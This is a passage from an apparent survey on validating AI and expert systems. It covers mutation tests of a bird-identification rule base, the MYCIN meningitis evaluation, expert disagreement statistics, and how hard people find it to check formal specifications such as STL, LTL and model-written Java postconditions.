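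The researchers then made 36 faulty copies of the program, each with one deliberate error, such as a missing condition or an extra rule. For each copy, they generated a set of positive cases and ran them through both the copy and the original. They counted an error as detected if the two programs gave different answers and they could trace the difference to that error. They detected 26 of the 36 errors.

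Seven of the ten escaped because the copy and the original agreed on all the positive cases. For example, suppose someone changes the black duck's upper limit from 24 inches to 20. All the positive cases generated from the faulty rule describe ducks under 20 inches, which the original also recognises. The error appears only with a duck between 20 and 24 inches long, which the faulty copy fails to identify. Including the negative cases would have revealed all seven errors, but would have increased the set from 317 cases to 1,380.

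The other three errors went undetected for different reasons. One was an extra rule that no other rule used, so it could not affect the identification of any bird. In another, the researchers had deleted a condition, but the generator's default value happened to satisfy it. In the last, they had deleted an entire rule, and because the generator worked only from the remaining rules, it produced no case for the missing bird.

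The group's papers give conflicting accounts of this last error. Michels and colleagues state that neither positive nor negative cases can reveal a deleted rule. The 1999 paper calls the error "not detectable" and leaves such errors to verification, but the 2002 paper says that including the negative cases solves the problem. The earlier account is more convincing because it explains why the generator fails. Verification doesn't help, however, if the specification also omits the bird, and the panel was supposed to find such omissions.

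Michels and colleagues had no access to a human expert for this experiment, so instead of a panel they used the original program, which they treated as an expert who was always right. Before they began, they corrected a rule that could never fire because it required a colour to be "white" when the program accepted only "whitish". But nobody compared the corrected program with an ornithologist's opinion or with actual birds. If its length limits for the black duck were wrong, the original and the copies would have agreed on the wrong limits.

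The figure of 26 out of 36 measures how well the generated cases detect changes to a program. That is useful information about the first step, but it is not evidence about the size of either gap or about whether the marks and competence weights work.

### What a panel would cost

In 2002 Knauf and colleagues estimated how long a full test of a system of this size would take with three experts. They assumed they could reduce the 1,380 cases to 345. Each expert would need about five minutes to answer a case, and one minute to mark each of the 1,380 answers (four for each of the 345 cases). Allowing for breaks and distractions, that came to two weeks for each expert.

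| Item | Time | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 6 weeks in total | $4,000 a week | $24,000 |
| Knowledge engineer and technician | 3 days in total | $600 a day | $1,800 |
| Total | | | $25,800 |

The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the software tools. It also depends heavily on the assumed reduction to 345 cases. If the experts had to work through all 1,380, their bill would be about $96,000. Knauf and colleagues point out that generating the cases by computer costs little compared with the experts' time, which is why they put so much effort into reducing the number of cases.

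### Ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN's developers ran a blind comparison with specialists almost twenty years before the bird experiment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested whether the program could choose suitable drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases from hospital records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis.

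For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN and one was the treatment the patient had actually received. The others came from five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The judges saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one came from a computer. They first wrote down what they would prescribe themselves, then classified each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

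| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs did not cover a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
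| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent on the evaluators' ratings. MYCIN scored higher than any of the humans, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The test covered only ten patients, so the sensible conclusion is that MYCIN performed about as well as good specialists.

A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that 35 per cent of MYCIN's advice was wrong, because the evaluators sometimes disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and called penicillin alone unacceptable. If all eight had been equally competent and sure, the formula of Jantke and colleagues would have given MYCIN a validity of 0.5 in this case because the specialists were evenly split.

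The last column of the table shows whether each prescription covered the microbe that the laboratory eventually identified, a standard that MYCIN's developers generally avoided. The results don't always match the ratings: the highest-rated specialist failed to cover the cause in one case, while the lowest-rated specialist covered it every time. Neither standard is sufficient alone, since a doctor can cover almost anything by prescribing several drugs. The doctors who treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

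Knauf and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles the MYCIN study's but name two differences. They use the same experts to answer and to mark, while MYCIN's developers used separate groups. They also allow for differences in competence, while the MYCIN study counted every evaluator equally. Using separate groups has a clear advantage, because no evaluator could favour a prescription she remembered writing. The evaluators still had opinions of their own, as the dispute over penicillin shows.

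### Language models under blind review

Researchers now compare language models with doctors in similar ways, though not always blind. Tassone, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, compared a GPT-4 chatbot with a hospital's own infection team on 43 cases of bacteria in the blood. Evaluators rated 13 per cent of the chatbot's recommendations as harmful or inadequate, against 4 per cent of the team's. But the evaluators were doctors at the same hospital, and they read the team's note and the chatbot's conversation on separate printouts, so they could probably tell which was which. They also used their own view of each case as the standard. The chatbot made some serious errors, such as wrong doses for patients with poor kidney function, but the exact difference between the two scores may be unreliable.

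A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how human specialists would have scored on the same cases. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review covering twelve studies of antibiotic advice, found that the models agreed with specialists about half the time on average. But MYCIN's evaluators found only 55.5 per cent of the Stanford specialists' prescriptions acceptable, and acceptability is an easier standard than agreement.

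A revision of the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) added an experiment comparing physicians with language models on 79 cases from the emergency room of a Boston hospital. Two experienced physicians and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer o1, each listed the possible diagnoses at three points: when the patient arrived, when an emergency doctor saw them and when the hospital admitted them. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them.

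The table shows how often each list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | Arrival | Emergency doctor | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.8% | 69.6% | 79.7% |
| Physician 1 | 54.4% | 60.8% | 75.9% |
| Physician 2 | 48.1% | 50.6% | 68.4% |

Unlike the panel that Jantke and colleagues described, the raters also had to guess whether each list came from a human or a machine. They answered "can't tell" about 84 per cent of the time, and Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the blinding had worked. That conclusion may be slightly optimistic for one rater, who answered "can't tell" for 83.5 per cent of the lists and guessed correctly for 14.8 per cent. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of this rater's guesses were correct.

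The raters had less room for personal preference than MYCIN's evaluators, because the scale measures how close a list comes to a known diagnosis. If the raters shared a mistaken view of the best treatment, it would not have affected the scores, although an error in the known diagnosis would have. The word "superhuman" in the title is harder to justify from this experiment, in which o1 did better than two physicians at one hospital. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home.

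## How reliable experts are as the standard of correctness

Blind marking makes it harder for experts to favour their own answers, but their opinion is still the standard of correctness. Its reliability depends on whether experts agree with one another, with their own earlier judgements and with the facts. People often treat one kind of agreement as evidence of the others.

Suppose three foragers sort ten mushrooms into poisonous and edible, and a month later sort the same ten again without recognising them. Mushrooms 1 to 4 are poisonous. Two of the foragers, Ann and Ben, learned from an old guidebook that wrongly lists 3 and 4 as edible.

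| Forager | Called poisonous, first time | Called poisonous, second time | Same answer both times | Right answers each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ben | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Cleo | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ann and Ben always agree with each other and never change their answers, but they would eat two poisonous mushrooms. Cleo changes her mind about two mushrooms, but she makes the fewest mistakes, and hers only waste food. She disagrees with Ann and Ben about three mushrooms, and a majority vote would overrule her on those.

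### Agreement and luck

Two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. English breast screening provides a large example, because two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 women whose two readers had worked independently. For the 86,287 women at their first screening, the decisions were:

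| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 5,179 | 3,076 |
| First reader does not | 2,466 | 75,566 |

The first and second readers agreed on 93.6 per cent of the women. But the first readers recalled only 9.6 per cent of them and the second readers 8.9 per cent. If they had picked women at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 83.3 per cent of the time, mostly on women neither recalled. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.936 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or about 0.62, which counts as "substantial" on a common scale.

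Quinn and colleagues warn that kappa can mislead when one answer is rare. At later screenings, where readers could compare the images with older ones, agreement rose to 97.2 per cent but kappa stayed at 0.62. Comparing kappas from different studies is therefore risky, and it is best to look at percentage agreement too.

Both figures measure agreement, not accuracy. *Percentage density, Wolfe's and Tabár's mammographic patterns* points out that kappa needs no assumption about which answer is correct. Among the women at first screening, doctors found cancer in 1,279 by the end of the next scheduled screening. The two readers had agreed about 1,148 of these women, but for 461 of them (40 per cent) they had agreed on no recall. Some of the cancers may have grown later, so these 461 decisions were not necessarily all mistakes. Still, each one raised the agreement figures as much as a correct joint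 decision would have.

### Reading the same image twice

Experts often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read the same 65 lung scans twice. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 between a radiologist's own two readings and from 0.36 to 0.73 between different radiologists. Even the most consistent radiologist changed 11 of the 65 readings.

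How reliable experts are depends on the case. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who re-examined the same breast tissue after six months. They repeated their diagnosis for 92 per cent of invasive cancers but only 53 per cent of benign samples with atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but are not cancerous.

Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, examined all three kinds of agreement together. They reanalysed data from 102 radiologists who read mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and 13 practitioners who read 300 spinal X-rays twice, three months apart. Follow-up established the correct diagnoses. On the second reading, the typical radiologist changed 21 per cent of the diagnoses and the typical practitioner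 changed 13 per cent.

To explain these changes, Litvinova and colleagues used a simple model in which an expert picks up a few clues from the image and goes with the majority of them. On a second reading she may pick up different clues. If P is her chance of reaching the right diagnosis for a case, she gives different answers on two readings either by being right and then wrong or by being wrong and then right:

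chance of changing her answer = P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P)

If P, the probability that an expert judges a case correctly, is 0.5, she changes her answer half the time when she judges the case again. If P is 0.9 or 0.1, she changes it 18 per cent of the time. An expert can thus be as consistent on cases she nearly always gets wrong as on those she nearly always gets right. Litvinova and colleagues call a case "wicked" if most of the clues point to the wrong answer.

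The data fitted this pattern. The more the experts disagreed about a case, the less confident each was and the more likely each was to change their diagnosis months later, even though they didn't know what the others had said. In the mammogram data, this held whether the majority was right or wrong. The X-rays included few cases where the majority was wrong, so they provide less evidence on this point. All the mammograms that the radiologists read twice came from women without cancer, so every error was a false alarm, and the figures don't show how consistently radiologists miss tumours.

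If experts' confidence mainly reflects how clearly the clues point one way, a validation method that gives more weight to confident experts will favour the prevailing view. This improves accuracy when the prevailing view is usually right, but reduces it in wicked cases, where the clues point most experts to the wrong answer.

### Three experts choose wine again

While trying to save experts' time, Knauf and colleagues found that the experts' opinions changed. For each of the three experts in their 2005 wine experiment, they wrote a software model that could stand in when the expert was away. If the expert had already considered a dinner, the model repeated the expert's latest answer. Otherwise, it used an answer from the colleague whose past answers were most similar to the expert's.

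The researchers reduced the 145 test cases generated from the 45 rules to 42 dinners and held four sessions with 28 dinners each, so that many dinners came up more than once. In each of the last three sessions, they compared one expert with that expert's model. The table shows how often the two chose the same wine for a dinner and how often they agreed on whether a wine was correct.

| Session | Expert | Same wine | Same mark | Total |
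|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 14 | 24 of 49 | 27 of 63 (43%) |
| 3 | 2 | 17 of 28 | 61 of 98 | 78 of 126 (62%) |
| 4 | 3 | 8 of 28 | 82 of 122 | 90 of 150 (60%) |

The totals differ slightly from those in the paper, which adds 17 and 61 to get 79 instead of 78. The paper also divides 27 by 53 instead of 63, which matters more because it raises the rate for session 2 from 43 to 51 per cent.

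Knauf and colleagues had hoped the models would improve from session to session, and thought the figures almost showed this. But each row covers a different expert, so the rise after session 2 may only mean that expert 1 was harder to predict. The model matched expert 1's marks no more often than a coin toss would, which is about half the time.

Some mismatches occurred because the model repeated what the expert had said before and the expert had since changed their mind. Others came from the model's design. If an expert's last response to a dinner was to choose a wine, the model marked that wine correct and every other wine wrong, although the expert might have been happy with several. An expert whose opinions never changed could therefore have scored badly. The researchers' own statement that all three experts changed their opinion "for a remarkable number of cases" is firmer evidence that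 they were inconsistent, though the researchers don't give the number. They thought the experts had interpreted some cases differently the second time, and that the right wine often depends on more than the three inputs.

The panel's collective verdict was unstable too. After each session, the researchers stored the best-rated wines. They expected fewer new winners each time for dinners they had already tested, but the share of these dinners with a new winner rose from 50 per cent in session 2 to 57 per cent in session 3 and 61 per cent in session 4. A specification that recorded the winners up to session 3 would have lacked a top-rated wine for 17 of the 28 dinners in session 4. The experts did not cause all of this instability, because the panel's membership also changed when a model took one expert's place in each session.

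A sample of three experts can show that such changes happen, but it can show very little about how common they are. Even if only 37 per cent of wine experts made such changes, all three experts in a random sample would do so about one time in twenty. These three were also volunteers, not a random sample. Nobody served the wines to diners, so the experiment can't show whether the experts' later judgments were better than their first ones.

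### When experience teaches

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman emphasised the biases in people's judgement, while Gary Klein, from an opposing school, studied how skilled people make decisions in real settings. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for the boundary between real skill and overconfidence. They concluded that evaluating an intuitive judgement requires knowing how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

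Chess meets both conditions well, because the rules never change and a bad move usually hurts the player within the hour. When a mammogram reader recalls a woman for further tests, the results soon show whether the recall was right. When she doesn't recall a woman who has cancer, the cancer may not come to light for years, and the reader may never hear about it. She can therefore learn much more about her false alarms than about the cancers she misses. A sommelier sees whether the guests enjoyed the wine but seldom learns whether they would have liked another one more.

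These conditions are about accuracy, which agreement doesn't guarantee. Ann and Ben agreed perfectly without any feedback because they had read the same book. Years of experience and the respect of colleagues are also poor substitutes for feedback, since a profession can keep teaching its students a mistaken rule until something exposes it.

### Criteria that change during grading

Sometimes an expert's answer changes because she has changed her mind about what to ask for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They had built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks on a language model's output, and they watched nine industry practitioners use it. They supplied a task in which the model had to pick out entities, such as companies, mentioned in 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs,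 but they discovered their criteria only by grading.

Two participants started by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns, so an output with four proper nouns out of five would have gone from failing to passing. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. Those grades would count as consistent in a study of self-agreement, even though they did not reflect the participant's judgment of the output.

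The hashtag question improved the specification because it led a participant to work out a preference that was not yet clear. It is less certain that relaxing the rule about proper nouns was an improvement. The participants may have realised that the old rule was too strict, or they may have relaxed it to match what this model could do. In the second case, the standard depended partly on the model it was meant to test, and the participants might have kept the strict rule if the model had been better.

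Shankar and colleagues infer that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people working on one task cannot establish such a general claim, but the observation fits what happens when knowledge engineers show experts a prototype. A grader can reduce the resulting inconsistency by regrading the early outputs with the final criteria, as some participants did.

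### Experts who grade language models

Experts who grade language models usually agree moderately well. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts checked answers to 101 professional tasks against each point of a detailed marking scheme and reached a kappa of 0.59. Physicians who marked answers to German clinical questions had kappas between 0.56 and 0.66, with 80 to 89 per cent raw agreement, according to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). Agreement depends heavily on the quality being judged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies that offered emotional support, and reached a kappa of 0.80 on the "Soothe" scale but only 0.40 on the "Endorse" scale.

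Some reported figures overstate how much experts agree. The experts in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reached "consensus" on 92 per cent of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but this meant only that at least two of the three gave the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, three people always reach consensus in this sense. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.34.

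The lowest agreement comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 model responses on eight scales from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The paper treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

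The lowest figure was for how clearly a response explained the AI's limitations. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. Random inconsistency would not produce such a regular gap. C explained in an interview that a response needed an explicit reminder to earn a high grade, while A cared most about whether the response could hurt someone. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's opinion.

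Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such disagreements, because they come from different clinical philosophies. That seems right about how often a chatbot should mention its limitations, which is partly a question of values. But psychiatrist B warned that a safe but cold reply may make someone close the chat and not try again, and researchers could test that prediction by observing users. In the earlier notation, the experts disagree partly about which pairs belong in R and partly about what R should be.

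Physicians in another study differed less in general strictness than the psychiatrists did, perhaps partly because their questions were narrower. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no marks by 186 physicians, each recording whether a model's response met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks, and the criterion explained 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent includes physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and their own inconsistency, which the analysis does not separate.

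People can also agree closely and be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), three people judged 100 records of AI agents using software tools and agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The researchers compared the majority's verdicts on 85 of these records with those of an automatic checker, which had access to the correct observations from the tools. The verdicts differed in 18 cases. When the researchers replayed the observations, the evidence supported the checker in 16 of these cases and the majority in none, with two unclear. The majority was therefore wrong about at least 16 of the 85 records, or about 19 per cent. The people had seen only a written description of what should have happened, so their errors probably came more from a lack of information than a lack of skill.

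### Better questions, larger panels and outcome data

These errors have known remedies, as defenders of expert judgement can point out. The remedies help, but each works on a different kind of error.

Structured questions mainly help experts agree with one another and with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but perhaps not by much, because these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. The expert raters in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64 on recorded conversations after several rounds of calibration. Litvinova and colleagues suggest asking an expert to look again whenever she is unsure, and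 using whichever answer she is more confident in. In their data this worked better than choosing between the two answers at random, though not on the wicked cases.

A structured process can also spread a mistake among experts. If the organiser of the mushroom test calibrates Cleo by giving her the old guidebook, all three foragers will agree, and nobody will object to eating mushrooms 3 and 4.

To judge more accurately, experts need a structure that leads them to something they can check. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for mathematics that is too hard for people to grade as a whole. Other models look for errors in a 50-page proof, for example, and a person decides whether a particular step really fails, rather than whether the whole proof is right. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but Marro and colleagues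 acknowledge that an answer in which nobody finds an error has only survived scrutiny. They also say that the method needs a field where errors leave checkable evidence, which rules out many questions about whether a reply comforts someone.

Larger panels give more stable average scores. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.27 for a single psychiatrist. By the standard formula for averages, ten psychiatrists who varied in the same way would reach about 0.79. A second panel of ten would then give much the same averages, even though its members disagreed with one another just as much. Jafari and colleagues are right that this would not settle whose philosophy is correct, but it could give a developer a repeatable compromise if that is all they need.

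Whether a larger panel is more accurate depends on how accurate and independent its members are. If nine experts judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time, but this falls to 27 per cent if each has a 40 per cent chance. An expert can be well above chance overall but below it on the cases that matter most. Experts are also seldom independent in practice, since they read the same textbooks.

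Adding language models to the panel may not supply the missing independence. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared the model that agreed best with human experts against 11 other models. When the judges chose between two replies to the same hateful message, that model's average agreement (kappa) was 0.39 with the other models but only 0.11 with the experts. The experts may have been wrong, but a dozen such models would not amount to a dozen independent opinions.

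Outcome data test accuracy directly, so they can show that a unanimous panel is wrong. Experts who see them regularly also get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for. But outcome data do not resolve the psychiatrists' differences over values, and they are often incomplete. Quinn and colleagues had no data from the next screening for 5 per cent of the women at first screening and 11 per cent of the others. Even a complete record could not show which of the 461 women already had a visible cancer when neither reader flagged her. To find that out, an expert would have to read the old mammograms again.

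## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant

A panel of experts can judge only a sample of a program's answers, but a formal specification covers every input, often in a few lines. It could therefore be easier for the experts to check whether the specification matches what they meant, if they can understand it. Researchers who extract rules for robots from data often claim that writing the rules in logic makes them easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on outsiders.

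### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Its main operators are F ("finally"), for something that happens at least once in a period, and G ("globally"), for something that holds throughout it. Here is an invented specification for a simple game in which a blue robot has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red robot:

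F≤30(flag) ∧ F≤30(home) ∧ G≤30(¬red)

The subscript "≤30" means "within the first 30 moves". So blue must be at the flag at some point, must be at home at some point, and must never be on a red robot's square. This sounds like a description of winning. But blue starts at home, so it meets the second condition before it moves. It can then walk to the flag and stay there, which satisfies the whole formula without winning the game. The writer should have put one condition inside the other:

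F≤30(flag ∧ F≤30(home)) ∧ G≤60(¬red)

Now blue has to reach the flag and, within 30 moves of doing so, be at home.

The 62 participants in the experiment judged specifications for a similar game on a grid. Each saw 30 cases, chosen at random from 60, and had to pick one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan that meets it loses. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

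On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored about 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 per cent, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

The participants did tend to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone using that method would approve the first formula above, since a robot that wins the game also satisfies it. To reject the formula, a reader has to think of a plan that satisfies it but fails to win the game.

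Some cases showed the specification in English or as a decision tree instead of a formula. Participants liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main problem. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would be perfect). The 13 participants who called themselves familiar with the subject were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

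The figure of 45 per cent does not measure how well engineers check specifications at work. The participants had only just learned the game, and nobody's job or safety depended on their answers. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and most real robots would need longer ones. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that making a specification formal is enough to let people check it.

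Siu later joined a team that tried to teach the skill through active learning, a standard method in which students work through problems themselves (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*). The task remained difficult even when participants showed their work.

### Misreading "until"

People also make mistakes when they write formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL that describes sequences of steps, in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

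They gave written questions to 90 students, then to 57 students from the next year's course, and then to 29 researchers who had used LTL. Finally, 11 more students answered questions while explaining their reasoning aloud. The tasks were to translate a formula into English, to translate English into a formula, and to judge whether a sequence of events, such as lights going on and off, satisfied a formula. The 29 researchers made errors similar to the students'. Translating English into LTL, which is what a specification writer has to do, caused the most errors.

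The operator U, "until", is one that people often misunderstood. Someone might translate "The gate stays locked until a visitor pays" as:

locked U paid

In LTL this means that a visitor eventually pays and that the gate stays locked until then. On a day when nobody comes to the zoo, the English sentence is true but the formula is false. A gate controller could not guarantee the formula, because it cannot make anyone pay.

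Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers to the questions about sequences of events. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, perhaps because they had studied logic and had only two answers to choose from. They too found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

Software can help by showing people what a formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes *STL Debugger*, which lets the user write a formula, inspect examples of its meaning and revise it. The researchers were formalising dangerous driving situations from an international standard for testing automated vehicles, and they found the tool useful for correcting their first attempts even though they had backgrounds in logic. For the robot game, such a tool might show a robot standing at the flag, and the user would see at once that the formula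 was wrong. The user still has to judge whether the examples match what they had in mind, but they no longer have to think of the bad plan themselves. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing examples, though they had not tested whether this improves accuracy.

### Specifications that a wrong program can meet

Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of natural-language statements into formal ones, seems to remove the need to write formulas, but someone who doesn't know the formal language can't easily check whether the translation is right. This problem applies to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. Harmonic, which makes Aristotle, says autoformalisation allows mathematicians and teachers to work with the system even if they don't know Lean.

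Requests to a programmer are often less complete than a mathematical problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking a language model for a program that removes duplicates from a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which leaves out every number that appeared more than once.

Lahiri expresses the second reading as a postcondition, a condition that the output must meet. Every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the output. This correctly rules out 1, 2, 3, 4, which settles the question Lahiri was discussing. But the postcondition still accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, although the user asked for duplicates to be removed. It also accepts 4, 3, 1, which may or may not matter to the user.

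Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A verifier could easily prove this program correct, even though it doesn't sort its input.

The table shows four possible specifications for sorting. The input is 2, 1, 2, so the right output is 1, 2, 2.

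| The output must be... | 1, 2, 2 (right) | 2, 1, 2 (wrong) | Empty list (wrong) | 1, 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in ascending order | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| in ascending order, with the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| in ascending order, with each number as often as in the input | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
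| as in the third row, but with each number larger than the one before | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Only the third specification is right. The first two are too weak, and the fourth is too strong, since no program can meet it for this input. A correct sorting program meets all three of the others, so a successful proof does not show which of them the specification's writer chose. A failed proof would at least draw attention to the fourth.

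Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Spec-Harness* how often language models write weak specifications. They had six models write specifications for 782 short Java methods, using 11 kinds of prompt, and also ran two older specification-writing programs. A verifier accepted 14,936 of the results. Of these, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, so they placed no condition on what the method returned. In more than half of those cases, the model had given back the method without any specification, so the verifier had nothing to check the method against.

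### Trying right and wrong outputs

A tester can look for weak specifications by pairing inputs with right and wrong outputs and checking which pairs the specification accepts. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts the right outputs and "complete" if it rejects the wrong ones. Other researchers reverse the two terms, so it is safer to say what the specification accepts and rejects.

Automated testing can find faults in a specification that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the output to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty output satisfies it even when the lists share elements, because it doesn't require every common element to appear. Automated testing exposed this fault, and found three wrongly labelled specifications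 and two inconsistent ones in the same collection.

Misu and colleagues built a more detailed version of the check. One of their examples is a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition requiring only that the output be some capital letter if the input is a lower-case letter. This would allow the method to turn "b" into "Q", or to return anything at all for a capital. The model's precondition, which states the inputs the method has to handle, also excluded valid characters such as "+". The verifier still accepted the specification. Fixing it would require a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition.

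Spec-Harness, their program, tests the two parts separately:

1. It runs the original method on selected inputs and records the outputs.
2. It asks the verifier whether the postcondition accepts each recorded output.
3. It changes each output, for instance by adding 1 to a number, and asks whether the postcondition rejects the result.
4. It asks whether the precondition admits the inputs that the method handled and excludes those on which it failed.

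Only 35.6 per cent of the accepted specifications passed at least three quarters of the tests in both step 2 and step 3. Houdini, an older tool, had the best record at satisfying the verifier but did worst on these tests. The verifier accepted its specifications for 94 per cent of the methods in one collection, but only 2 per cent reached the three-quarters standard. Houdini tended to produce preconditions that contradicted one another, and because no valid input could satisfy them all, the specification required nothing of the method.

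Misu and colleagues had two doctoral students rate 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores. Spec-Harness's result matched the students' joint verdict on adequacy in 67 cases. This is useful for an automatic test that takes little effort to run, but the test could still be wrong about many specifications. Most of the mismatches involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs.

The test compares a specification with the behaviour of an existing program. Nobody has to judge the specification during the test, but someone must already have decided that the program is correct. If the case-swapping method wrongly turned "b" into "C", step 1 would record "C" as the correct output, and a specification that required "B" would score lower. When there is no trusted program, as with newly generated code, a person has to supply or approve the correct outputs.

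A specification's score also depends on which wrong outputs the tester chooses. If the tester checks the sorting specifications only with lists that are out of order, the weakest specification in the table will get full marks.

### Trying mutated programs

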